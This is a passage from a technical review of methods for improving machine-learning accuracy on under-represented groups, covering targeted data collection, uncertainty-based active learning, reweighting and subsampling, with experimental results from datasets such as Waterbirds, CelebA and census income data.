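For the African group, the choice of which 3,500 people to keep changed accuracy by 2.8 points, about twice the drop from removing half the group at random. The choice mattered less for the Indian group and hardly at all for the others. Small differences may be noise, since in another comparison, removing 1,000 people at random from the whole dataset raised accuracy on the African group by 0.4 points.

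Neto and colleagues also used the scores to remove data from all four groups together. One version, which favoured people with many typical photographs, removed a quarter of the dataset. Accuracy on the African group, which was the lowest in every version, was then 93.7%, about the same as with the full dataset. Removing the same amount at random gave 92.4%.

A low score can mean that a person is mislabeled, so part of the effect may come from removing label errors. The thinning method still helped after the researchers replaced the labels with the classifier's own predictions, which suggests that label errors don't fully explain the effect. The experiments only removed data, so they do not show that buying more typical faces would bring an equal gain. A model trained on typical faces might also do worse on less typical members of the same group, and a single accuracy figure for the group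 would hide this.

The result makes learning curves harder to rely on for a developer who pays per image. Slice Tuner works best when all new examples from a group help about equally. If some African faces help much more than others, the curve describes the average value of the images the current supplier sends, and a new supplier could change it.

### A narrower gap without the women

The gap can also mislead an experimenter who measures the value of a group's data by leaving it out. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the perceived sex and ethnicity of the faces in 16,256 photographs. They trained a face detector, then trained it again without one of the groups. All training sets had the same number of images, and the results are averages over three runs.

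| Training data | Women's faces found | Men's faces found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sexes | 76.0% | 73.0% | 3.0 points |
| No women | 74.5% | 73.1% | 1.4 points |
| No men | 78.8% | 71.1% | 7.7 points |

Leaving women out halved the gap, almost entirely because the detector found fewer women. Men, the worse-off group, gained only 0.1 points. This levelling down resembles Hong and colleagues' result for Caucasian faces. Including women therefore helped women without appreciably hurting men, but it widened the gap.

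Including men in the training set raised detection of men from 71.1% to 73.0% and lowered detection of women from 78.8% to 76.0%. Detection of women may have fallen because the training set had a fixed size, so images with men replaced images with women. Hong and colleagues enlarged the training set instead and found no such trade-off, so results from changing a dataset's mix may not hold when a developer adds data.

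The same experiment with ethnic groups supports collecting data from the group on which the detector performs worst. The detector found Black faces least often, and it found only 83.5% of them when the training set contained none. It found 85.7% of Black faces when the researchers left out Asian faces instead, and 86.5% when they left out Indian faces. Detection of Asian faces was no worse without Asian training images than when another group was missing, so the detector could apparently learn to find them from other groups' faces.

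### From held-back data to real purchases

These experiments are good evidence that the choice of group can affect performance, because the researchers control what they add. However, most of the added data come from the same source as the starting set and already have labels. Moussi and colleagues discarded any photograph containing a face that their single annotator could not classify, and Tae and Whang removed obvious mistakes by hand. A company that buys a million photographs of faces can't check them all that way, and wrong labels could lead it to spend part of its budget on the wrong group.

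The four-cent price of a photograph already on the web is also a poor guide to the cost of recruiting a patient or sequencing a genome. Hong and colleagues warn that collecting more face images from a marginalised group can violate privacy and consent, and may contribute to surveillance of that group. They advise developers to assess these harms before deciding to collect.

Like the sampling rules, these experiments cover only groups that someone has named. Hong and colleagues' face datasets put everyone into one of four racial categories, with none for people of mixed ancestry. If a model failed mainly on older women within one category, collecting more faces from that category at random would mostly add people the model already recognised well.

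## Experiments that find rare cases without group labels

Developers can't collect more data from the groups a model fails on if they don't know which groups those are, but they can still use active learning. If the model has low confidence on rare inputs, uncertainty sampling will select them even though nobody has labeled them as rare.

### The active learning loop

The developer starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples, then repeats four steps:

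1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Use the model to score every example in the pool.
3. Pay annotators to label the batch of examples with the highest scores.
4. Add the batch to the training set and train the model again.

The classic score for uncertainty sampling is least confidence:

$$a(x) = -\max_y \; p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$ for input $x$. If the highest probability is 98% for one photograph and 55% for another, their scores are −0.98 and −0.55, and annotators label the second photograph first because its score is higher. Other versions use the margin between the two most probable labels, or the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the labels. With only two labels, all three versions rank the pool in the same order.

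### Two cues in conflict

A model trained on Waterbirds can learn from two cues, the bird and the background. Suppose it adds the evidence from both on a log-odds scale, where zero means a probability of 50% and larger numbers mean higher confidence. Cues that point to the same label then reinforce each other, and conflicting cues partly cancel. The table shows three invented models of this kind.

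| Weight on the bird | Weight on the background | Confidence when cues agree | Confidence when cues conflict | Prediction when cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 92% | 62% | Wrong |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 95% | Wrong |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% | Right |

The model that uses both bird and background mislabels landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, but with much lower confidence than on ordinary images. Uncertainty sampling therefore selects these mismatched images first. Their correct labels always match the bird, so training on them raises the weight on the bird and lowers the weight on the background.

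The model that uses only the background is as confident on mismatched images as on the others, so its confidence scores don't help find them. Uncertainty sampling works only if the model has already learned something about the birds from its first few labels.

### Gains with pretrained models

Pretraining can give a model useful features for both cues before anyone labels an example. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on four datasets and compared uncertainty sampling with labelling the same number of random examples from the same pool.

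Besides Waterbirds, they used Treeperson, a set of 8,638 unedited photographs where the task is to say whether a person is present. In the training data, 90% of the photographs with people contain a building, and 90% of those without people contain a tree. The iWildCam task is to identify species in wildlife-camera photographs, most of which show no animal. The Amazon task is to predict star ratings from the text of reviews by people who do not appear in the training data.

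| Dataset | Gain in average accuracy over random labelling | Labels needed to match random labelling's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 20% |
| iWildCam | 9 points | 56% |
| Treeperson | 2 points | 63% |
| Amazon reviews | 1 point | 77% |

Most of the gain on Waterbirds came from the mismatched birds, where accuracy rose by an average of 25 points across the two small groups. On the Amazon reviews, accuracy for reviewers at the 10th percentile rose by 2.5 points. In both cases the weaker cases gained more than the average, though neither figure is quite a worst-group accuracy. On Treeperson, even the better method correctly classified only about half of the mismatched photographs.

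The Waterbirds average rose so much only because half the evaluation images are mismatched. If 5% were mismatched, as in the training set, the same 25-point gain on those images would raise the average by 1.25 points.

The selected examples fit the explanation from conflicting cues. On both Waterbirds and Treeperson, uncertainty sampling picked mismatched images far more often than random labelling would. A preference for the rarer class can't fully explain this, because landbirds on water belong to the larger class. On the Amazon reviews, uncertainty sampling favoured low star ratings and rare product categories, although the model had no information about the categories. When Tamkin and colleagues raised the share of Waterbirds training images with matching backgrounds from 50% to 95%, accuracy fell much less with uncertainty sampling than with random labelling.

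Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling either gave no benefit or reduced performance on all three image datasets, even after the researchers tried a range of training settings. The amount of pretraining data may matter too. On iWildCam, uncertainty sampling beat random labelling with two networks pretrained on a larger image collection, but not with one pretrained on a smaller collection. Using a deeper network made no difference.

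Tamkin and colleagues' proposed explanation is that pretraining makes the relevant features linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's internal values can distinguish them. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on those values to identify which of four combinations of bird type and background an image showed. Its accuracy was 40.2% with the pretrained network and 31.1% with the untrained one, against 25% for guessing. For waterbirds on land, the smallest group, accuracy was 63.0% with the pretrained network and 19.4% with the untrained one.

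This is suggestive, but 40% is still poor separation, and networks with and without pretraining differ in many other ways. Pretraining is also not always enough. In preliminary tests on tumour tissue and satellite images, which look little like ordinary photographs, uncertainty sampling did no better than random labelling and sometimes did worse.

### Comparison with reweighting

Tifrea, Hill and Yang (2023), in *Improving Class and Group Imbalanced Classification with Uncertainty-Based Active Learning*, note that uncertainty sampling often fails to beat random labelling on average accuracy. They find that it is competitive on worst-subpopulation accuracy when the data are severely imbalanced. In their experiments, it outperformed methods designed to help the worst subpopulation, including reweighting, and they prove a theoretical result that agrees with these findings.

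New labels might have this advantage because finding more mismatched images reduces the weight each one needs. Suppose a developer labels 300 random images, of which 15 are mismatched. To give the mismatched images half the total influence, the developer has to weight each of them 19 times as heavily as a matched image. If losses vary equally within both kinds, the weighted average loss is then as uncertain as one from just 57 images split evenly between them. If uncertainty sampling found 100 mismatched images among the 300, each would need only twice the weight of a matched one, and the average would be as uncertain as one from 267 evenly split images. Reweighting is the only option for a developer with no unlabelled examples or no money for labels.

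### Choosing examples by their effect on the gap

Unlike uncertainty sampling, the method that Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Fairness Without Harm* aims at particular groups. It requires sensitive attributes such as race or sex only for a small validation set, not for the training data or the pool.

The method estimates how the model would change after one small training step on a candidate example. Let $\ell$ be the training loss, $\eta$ the step size and $z_n$ the validation examples. If $\phi$ is a smooth measure of the gap between groups, the effect of candidate $x'$ with label $y'$ on the gap is approximately

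$$-\eta \sum_n \big\langle \nabla \ell(x', y'),\; \nabla \phi(z_n) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. A negative result therefore means that training on the candidate should narrow the gap. Replacing $\phi$ with the ordinary loss gives the effect on accuracy. Both formulas need a label for the candidate, so each round starts with a guess:

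1. The current model supplies a provisional label for every example in the pool.
2. The algorithm keeps the examples that should neither widen the gap nor raise the validation loss.
3. Annotators label the examples with the largest predicted reduction in the gap. The algorithm repeats the calculation with the true labels and replaces any example that no longer qualifies.
4. The model trains on the new examples, and the algorithm rejects the update if validation accuracy falls too far.

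The replacements mean that a developer may pay for more labels than the model trains on.

Pang and colleagues tested the method on face photographs from CelebA. They started with 2% of the training data labelled and used the rest as the pool. The tasks included recognising smiles and judging whether a person looked young, with groups defined by sex. At similar accuracy, the gaps between groups were smaller than with random labelling, an uncertainty method or a method that considers only the effect on accuracy. The result held when they cut the validation set to nearly 400 photographs, a fifth of its usual size.

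Results on tabular data were more mixed. On the Adult income data, the method had the smallest gap between age groups in equality of opportunity, which compares how often the model correctly identifies positive cases in each group. It did about as well as the other methods on demographic parity, which compares how often the model predicts a positive outcome in each group.

These experiments are weaker evidence about the worst group because both measures are gaps, which can shrink without that group improving. On CelebA with a small labelling budget, one comparison method, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, nearly eliminated the gap, but its accuracy was only about 50%. Pang and colleagues' method includes a validation check that guards against such a collapse, but it checks average accuracy, so it could miss a loss on a small group.

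### When the model is confidently wrong

Uncertainty sampling can also reinforce the bias of the first model. Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, warn that standard active learning often overfits its initial decision boundary and then fails to find minority examples elsewhere in the pool. Ng, Sharmanska and colleagues, in *Disagreement-based Active Learning for Robustness Against Subpopulation Shifts*, argue that a biased starting model can select batches mainly from the majority.

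One method trains two models on the labelled data, one with standard training and one with reweighting. Their predictions should differ mainly on the minority, so the algorithm selects the examples from the pool where they differ most. The pool needs no group labels, but annotators have to record the group of every example they label.

On CelebA, Ng and colleagues began with 100 labelled photographs, about four of them from rare combinations of label and group. Their method had the highest worst-group accuracy for roughly the first 500 labels. After that, ordinary margin sampling caught up, while random labelling stayed behind. In this test, the starting model's bias delayed the gains from uncertainty sampling but did not prevent them. A simpler fix, using the reweighted model's margins, helped slightly on CelebA but did much worse than ordinary margin sampling on a dataset of coloured digits.

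Another remedy is to correct the confidence scores. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, showed that poor calibration makes uncertainty sampling less useful. When they distorted a model's confidence on handwritten digits, the least-confidence rule chose less informative examples and accuracy fell.

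The method uses labelled examples with similar predictions to estimate the calibration error of each example in the pool. If the model is 95% confident about an image but only 70% of similar predictions were right, the estimated error is about 25 percentage points. The method selects the examples with the largest errors first and breaks ties by choosing the one the model is least confident about.

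| Dataset | Random labelling | Least confidence | Calibrated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93.2% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.6% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (garments) | 77.9% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 63.8% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

The table gives average accuracy after the last round of labelling. The calibrated method beat least confidence by 0.4 to 2.3 points, although on CIFAR-10 an existing method that also seeks varied examples matched it. Bui and colleagues also tried setting aside 20% of the labelled data to correct the model's confidence after training, but accuracy was much lower because this left fewer examples to train on.

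Improving a model's average calibration can still leave it overconfident on a hidden group. Suppose a model labels Waterbirds images by background alone, with 85% confidence on water and 98% on land. If those are the rule's accuracies on each background in the training data, the model is perfectly calibrated there, yet it mislabels every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Bui and colleagues' estimate cannot detect this problem because it compares examples only by their predictions, and these birds get the same predictions as the correctly labeled birds on the same background.

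The least-confidence rule would then choose images with water backgrounds, about 15% of which show landbirds, three times the overall share of mismatched images. But it would select no waterbirds on land, the smallest group, until it had used up all the water images.

One protection is to use part of the labelling budget on random examples, including some where the model is confident. Rittler and Chaudhuri's multi-group method has a similar safeguard, labelling a sample of the examples on which the candidate models agree. Random sampling finds rare cases slowly, but it does not depend on the model's estimate of which examples are difficult.

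### Rare classes and wrong labels

Labelling the examples with predicted probabilities near 0.5 can also work poorly when one class is much rarer than the other. Suppose most pool examples that score above 0.8 for the rare class belong to it, while 95% of those between 0.4 and 0.8 belong to the common class. The least-confidence rule selects examples near 0.5, so most of the newly labelled examples would belong to the common class. Labelling examples with scores around 0.8 would give a more even mix.

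Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation*, developed an algorithm called DIRECT that looks for this better cut-off. It ranks the pool by the model's score and seeks the point that separates the two classes with the fewest mistakes. Half of each batch goes towards finding the point:

1. The algorithm marks off a range of the ranking that should contain the best cut-off.
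2. Annotators label random examples from that range.
3. The algorithm counts how many labelled examples would fall on the wrong side of each possible cut-off, then narrows the range.

After repeating the last two steps, the method fills the other half of the batch with the examples closest to the estimated cut-off. With more than two classes, it does this for each class against all the others.

DIRECT compares total classification errors, so one annotator mistake influences it less than it influences an earlier method called GALAXY. GALAXY searches for every place in the ranking where the label changes from one class to the other. A single wrong label can create a false change, and GALAXY then requests more labels around it.

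Nuggehalli and colleagues report that, on imbalanced datasets, DIRECT needed over 60% fewer labels than the best existing method and over 80% fewer than random labelling. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight. With correct labels on a two-class version of CIFAR-100, GALAXY did slightly better than DIRECT. When the researchers changed 20% of the labels at random, the existing active learning methods did worse than random labelling, while DIRECT still beat random labelling with over 60% fewer labels.

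Label noise is especially harmful to uncertainty sampling because noisy examples can look informative. A photograph may get a low confidence score because it shows something rare, or because it is too blurred for anyone to identify. Labeling the blurred photograph adds little, and annotators are more likely to get it wrong. Tamkin and colleagues therefore list fairly clean labels as a condition for their approach. Well-trained annotators can supply them but charge more per example, which reduces the savings from needing fewer labels.

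DIRECT also performed well on satellite images, where Tamkin and colleagues had found no gain from uncertainty sampling. The two tests differ in the pretrained model, the training method and the selection rule, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped, but it suggests that the earlier failure was not inherent to satellite images.

Two of the methods in the comparison, which choose examples that resemble known members of the rare class, found more of that class than DIRECT but had lower balanced accuracy. Finding as many rare examples as possible is not the best strategy either, because examples that the model already recognises with confidence add little, even when they are rare.

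The experiments with DIRECT concern rare classes, which an annotator's label reveals. Hidden groups are harder to find because the class label doesn't reveal them. Drawing equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds at random from Waterbirds would balance the classes, but still only 5% of the images would be mismatched. DIRECT might find more mismatched images by choosing examples near its cut-off, but these experiments did not test that.

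### Cases missing from the pool

A selection rule can't find examples that aren't in the pool. If a group makes up one in 10,000 inputs, a random pool of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of it. A larger pool helps only if it comes from a source where the group occurs. For example, a million more photographs from cameras that run only during the day won't include animals that come out only at night.

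Even if the pool contains enough rare cases, a developer with no group labels could collect the right examples and still be unable to tell whether the worst group had improved. Tamkin and colleagues chose their training settings without a separate validation set, stopping each run when the training loss fell to 0.1% of its starting value. Unlike group DRO on Waterbirds, this approach needs no extra rare examples for tuning. But they still needed to know the backgrounds of the evaluation images to find that accuracy on mismatched birds had risen by 25 points.

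## Experiments that combine new data with robust training

Tifrea, Hill and Yang compared uncertainty sampling with reweighting as alternatives, but a developer can use both. Two sets of experiments come close to the four-model comparison needed to show whether the benefits add together, although neither uses group DRO to train the final model.

### An extra output that predicts under-representation

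*Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play* (Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023) attributes the overconfidence that undermines uncertainty sampling to the network's internal representation, which often keeps only features that help predict the label. As a result, a waterbird on land may have almost the same representation as an ordinary landbird.

Their method, introspective self-play, gives the network a second output. The first predicts the label $y$ as usual. The second predicts $b$, which is 1 if the example comes from an under-represented group and 0 otherwise. Both outputs use the same internal representation $h(x)$, and training minimizes the sum of their losses:

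$$L\big(y, f_y(x)\big) + L_b\big(b, f_b(x)\big), \qquad f_b(x) = \beta^\top h(x) + c$$

Because the second output is a weighted sum of the values in $h(x)$, the network can give two examples different values of $b$ only if it represents them differently. Let $o(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the under-represented groups divided by its probability in the other groups. For a network that has learned to predict $b$ well, Liu and colleagues prove that

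$$\lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\lVert \beta \rVert}\,\left| \log \frac{o(x_1)}{o(x_2)} \right|$$

If $o$ is 10 for a waterbird on land and 0.1 for a landbird on land, the logarithm of the ratio is about 4.6. With a weight vector $\beta$ of length 2, the two representations must be at least 2.3 apart. The guarantee is weaker if $\beta$ is longer.

The network's last layer estimates uncertainty from the distance between a new input and the labelled examples. A rare example in the pool now lies far from the common examples and has few labelled neighbours of its own kind, so the network stays uncertain about it. In an artificial test with 5,000 points, including two minority groups of fewer than five points each, standard and introspective training produced nearly the same decision boundary. The standard model was confident in regions without data, while the introspective model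 remained uncertain there, especially near the rare points.

A developer without group labels has to estimate $b$. The method trains several models, each on part of the labelled data, and for each example compares the predictions of models trained on it with those of models that were not. The difference is usually large for a rare example, because the models trained on it tend to get it right and the others wrong. It should be smaller for a mislabelled example, provided that regularization stops the models from memorizing the wrong label. A single model's training error would not distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones.

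Which groups need extra examples depends on how hard they are to learn as well as on their size. Liu and colleagues extend Rolf and colleagues' formula and rank each group by $\gamma_g\, c_g^{-1/p}$, where $\gamma_g$ is its share of the population, $c_g$ measures how hard it is to learn and $p$ is how fast its error falls with more data. The best training set for a mixture of average and worst-group error gives extra weight to the groups with the lowest values. If $p$ is one half, a group with 20% of the population and a difficulty of 1 has a value of 0.2. A group with 30% of the population and a difficulty of 2 has a value of 0.075, so it comes first even though it is larger.

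### Crossing data collection with reweighting

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the census income task, the rare groups were high-earning women and non-white people. They began with 2,500 random records and added 1,500 in each of eight rounds, reaching 14,500 of the 32,561 available. The second task was detecting toxic comments, with 16 groups defined by the identity a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. They began with 50,000 comments and ended with 170,000 of the 405,130 available. Some versions of the method used group labels in the labelled data, but the pool never had them.

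With those labels, introspective self-play found 90.7% of the rare-group census records, compared with 47.5% for random collection. Without group labels, choosing the records with the highest predictive variance found 83.9% of the rare ones, while choosing the records on which ten networks disagreed most found 27.6%, fewer than random collection.

The researchers then trained a new model on each collected dataset, giving extra weight to the examples they had flagged as under-represented. The next table shows the results for each combination of the two remedies on the census data. Each score is the average of overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, so a model with 90% overall and 60% on its worst group would score the same as one with 80% and 70%.

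| Basis for extra weight in the final model | Random data | Margin sampling | Variance sampling | Variance sampling with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 69.2 | 66.9 | 71.9 | 72.0 |
| Training error | 70.6 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 74.3 |
| Estimated under-representation | 69.2 | 69.4 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| True group | 74.6 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 |

Here targeted collection helped at least as much with reweighting as without it. Compared with standard training on random data, targeted collection with group labels raised the score by 2.8 points, reweighting by true group raised it by 5.4, and the two together raised it by 9.3. The selection rule still mattered, since margin sampling lowered the score by 2.3 points under standard training.

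Liu and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy separately for two of these combinations, both of which use reweighting by true group. It was 65.9% with random data and 77.4% with targeted data. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that new data can help the worst group even when training already favours it. The gain probably came with a drop in overall accuracy, from 83.3% to 79.6% if the two reported measures describe the same models.

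The experiment uses Group DRO only to train the model that selects examples. That model found 75.5% of the rare census records, and the final reweighted model reached 72.9% on its worst group. That was better than random collection but worse than introspective self-play.

The results for toxic comments are much less favourable to new data:

| Basis for extra weight in the final model | Random data | Diversity sampling | Margin sampling | Margin sampling with group labels |
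|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 69.8 | 69.9 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Training error | 75.8 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Estimated under-representation | 77.6 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| True group | 71.1 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 71.3 |

Reweighting random data by estimated under-representation raised the score by 7.8 points, while targeted collection under standard training raised it by at most 0.5. Only one combination clearly beat reweighted random data, and it needed group labels to select the examples. The scores were reported without margins of error, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

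The apparent advantage of targeted data on this task came from the reweighting. In the main comparison, the version without group labels reached 59.7% on the worst group, against 49.0% for random collection, but the random baseline weighted its examples using the true groups, while the other model used estimated under-representation. When both used the estimate, random data had the higher combined score, 77.6 against 75.8.

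Weighting by true group had so little effect here partly because the group labels were incomplete. A comment counted as mentioning a group only if every rater agreed, which left out many comments that plausibly mentioned one.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested how much the choice of groups affects group DRO, resampling and two other methods. They trained 306 models on four image and text datasets and found that some groupings gave worse results than standard training. Their set-up imitates a real case in which a chest X-ray model performed worse for one sex, but rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as shortcuts. On test data balanced for these devices, the model performed equally well for both sexes. Collecting more X-rays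 from the worse-off sex would probably not have fixed the problem either, but collecting images of sick patients without drains would have addressed it.

### Why added examples can have little effect

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give two reasons why simply adding well-chosen examples to the training set can waste them.

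One problem with adding only a few examples is dilution, since 100 examples added to 4,500 carry only 2.2% of the weight in the average loss. The other is memorization, since a large network can learn the correct answers for 100 unusual birds individually and still rely on the background for all other images. Group DRO had the same memorization problem before Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularization.

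Chew and Wang instead keep the new batch separate and use it to test what the model learns from the old data. For one round, the training objective is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)$$

The second term is the loss on the new batch after a simulated training step of size $\eta$ on the old data. For a small step, the objective is approximately

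$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + L_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

The last term favors parameters for which a step that improves the model on the old data also improves it on the new batch. Suppose the old data consist mostly of birds on their usual backgrounds and the new batch of birds on mismatched ones. A step that makes the model rely more on the bird helps on both. But a step that makes it rely more on the background helps on the old data and hurts on the new, so the two gradients point in opposite directions and the objective rises.

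Over several rounds, cumulative active meta-learning bases the simulated step for each batch on the whole objective from the previous round, which already includes the earlier batches. Ordinary meta-learning would instead treat each round as a separate task.

The objective also weights each new example 45 times as heavily as an old one, because both terms are averages and a batch of 100 counts as much as the original 4,500 labels. Part of any benefit could therefore come from this reweighting.

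### Active learning with a changed training method

Chew and Wang started each run with 4,500 labelled examples and added batches of 100 until they had 5,000. They used pretrained networks and repeated every run with three random seeds. One of their datasets, Dominoes, consists of images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object. The task is to name the object, but in most training images the digit predicts it. They also used an enlarged version of Waterbirds and the CivilComments set of online comments. In both, a similar shortcut gives the right label for about 95% of the training data.

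The table shows accuracy on the test examples where the shortcut fails. Confidence sampling is the least-confidence rule, and BADGE selects a batch that is both uncertain and varied.

| Dataset | Training method | Random queries | Confidence queries | BADGE queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | Ordinary | 25.4% | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| Dominoes | Meta-learning | 29.1% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 43.8% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
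| Waterbirds | Meta-learning | 57.8% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| CivilComments | Ordinary | 40.1% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| CivilComments | Meta-learning | 49.2% | 58.0% | 62.7% |

In all six comparisons with random queries, informed queries helped more under meta-learning than under ordinary training. On Dominoes, informed queries raised minority accuracy by 15 points even with ordinary training. On CivilComments they made almost no difference under ordinary training, but accuracy reached 58% to 63% when they were combined with meta-learning. BADGE did worse than random queries on Waterbirds under ordinary training but gave the best result there under meta-learning.

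A third selection rule, CoreSet, which selects examples to cover the whole range of the pool, gave similar results. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% under ordinary training to 68.8% under meta-learning on Dominoes, and from 39.1% to 63.1% on CivilComments. On average, 54.4% of the examples it selected came from minority groups, compared with 35.8% for confidence sampling, 30.0% for BADGE and 3.6% for random queries. BADGE's poor result on Waterbirds under ordinary training therefore fits the view that finding rare examples is not enough if training makes little use of them.

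Meta-learning also helped when the queries were random. On Waterbirds, random queries with meta-learning gave 57.8%, compared with 49.6% for confidence queries with ordinary training. Changing only the training method therefore worked better on this dataset than changing only how the queries were chosen.

The exact cause of the improvement is unclear. Chew and Wang compare their method only with ordinary training, in which every example counts equally. They don't test a model that simply gives the new batches more weight, or one that treats each round as a separate task. Meta-learning also raised ordinary test accuracy by 6.9 points on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with no designated minority groups, so some of its effect may have little to do with spurious correlations.

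The objective also does not rule out memorization by itself. A network that fitted the old and new examples perfectly would have losses and gradients near zero, so the whole objective would be near zero too. Consistent with this, the advantage on Dominoes was larger with a stronger penalty on large parameters. It was also larger when the batches contained more minority examples. The extra computation increased the time for one run on Waterbirds from 5 hours to 14.

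The reported measure pools all examples where the shortcut fails, so one group could still do much worse than the pooled figure. Chew and Wang also left out methods that require group labels, including group DRO. Their results are good evidence that the value of new data depends on how the model trains on them, but they don't show how much targeted queries would add to group DRO.

### Discarding data instead of collecting more

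Before acquiring new examples, a developer can try to make better use of the existing ones. The simplest method is subsampling, which keeps all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from every other group. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling with more complicated methods on four datasets. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and repeated each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

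| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead over subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because negation words appear in only a small part of the data, so the model still has to learn other features, and discarding most examples leaves too few to learn them from.

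Subsampling was also about seven times faster than group DRO and depended much less on regularization. With only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12.0 for reweighting, but by 1.5 for subsampling. The theory of linear classifiers suggests why. If a classifier can separate the training data perfectly and trains for long enough without regularization, it settles on the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class. Giving an example more weight does not change this boundary, but removing one can, because different examples may then be nearest.

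Standard training itself reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Much of the difference probably comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on test data fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. It may therefore be better to collect group labels for a validation set before collecting new training examples.

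Idrissi and colleagues use these results to question the "mantra" of just collecting more data. The results are evidence against collecting more of everything, but not against collecting more from the smallest group. That group limits the size of the balanced training set, so 56 more images of waterbirds on land would let a developer keep 448 images instead of 224.

### Why fewer examples can give a better boundary

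Discarding data helps even though more data normally means less error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) explains this through the most extreme examples in each class. The analysis covers linear classifiers that separate the training data perfectly and place the boundary halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes.

Suppose each example has a single measurement. The majority class is centred at −4 and the minority class at 4, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at zero minimises the error rate of the worse-off class. Among 10,000 majority examples, the one nearest the minority class will typically be about 3.85 above its class centre. Among 100 minority examples, the one nearest the majority class will typically be about 2.5 below its class centre. The boundary halfway between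 these two examples is at about 0.67, closer to the minority class, and makes minority errors about 14 times as common as a boundary at zero would.

Keeping only 100 majority examples makes the two extremes about equally far from their centres, which brings the boundary back to around zero. Collecting 9,900 more minority examples would do the same without discarding any data. Collecting 990,000 more majority examples would move the boundary further from zero, to about 1.2.

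The effect depends on the tails of the distribution. If the measurements were spread evenly over a fixed range, even a modest sample would include values close to the edge, and a larger sample could not reach much further. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling reduces the worst class's error when the data follow a bell curve and the imbalance is large enough, but has no general benefit when the data are evenly spread.

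A similar result holds when the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not. If the distributions have tails, the majority groups can extend so far that the minority examples lie behind them and no longer affect the boundary. The classifier then uses the spurious feature as if the minority groups were missing. If the distributions have no tails, the classifier learns to ignore that feature as the groups grow.

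To test whether this matters for neural networks, Chaudhuri and colleagues refitted the final layer of networks that had already had standard training, using a subsample with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were almost as large when they reduced each image to four numbers, a setting closer to their theory. The groups did have tails, so the explanation is plausible, but the test does not rule out other explanations.

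### Removing the examples that do harm

Subsampling discards majority examples at random, including many that do no harm. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, developed a method called D3M that tries to remove only the harmful ones. It estimates how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer for each validation example, then averages these effects within each group. If $\tau_i(g)$ is the average effect of training example $i$ on group $g$ and $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss, the example's score is

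$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

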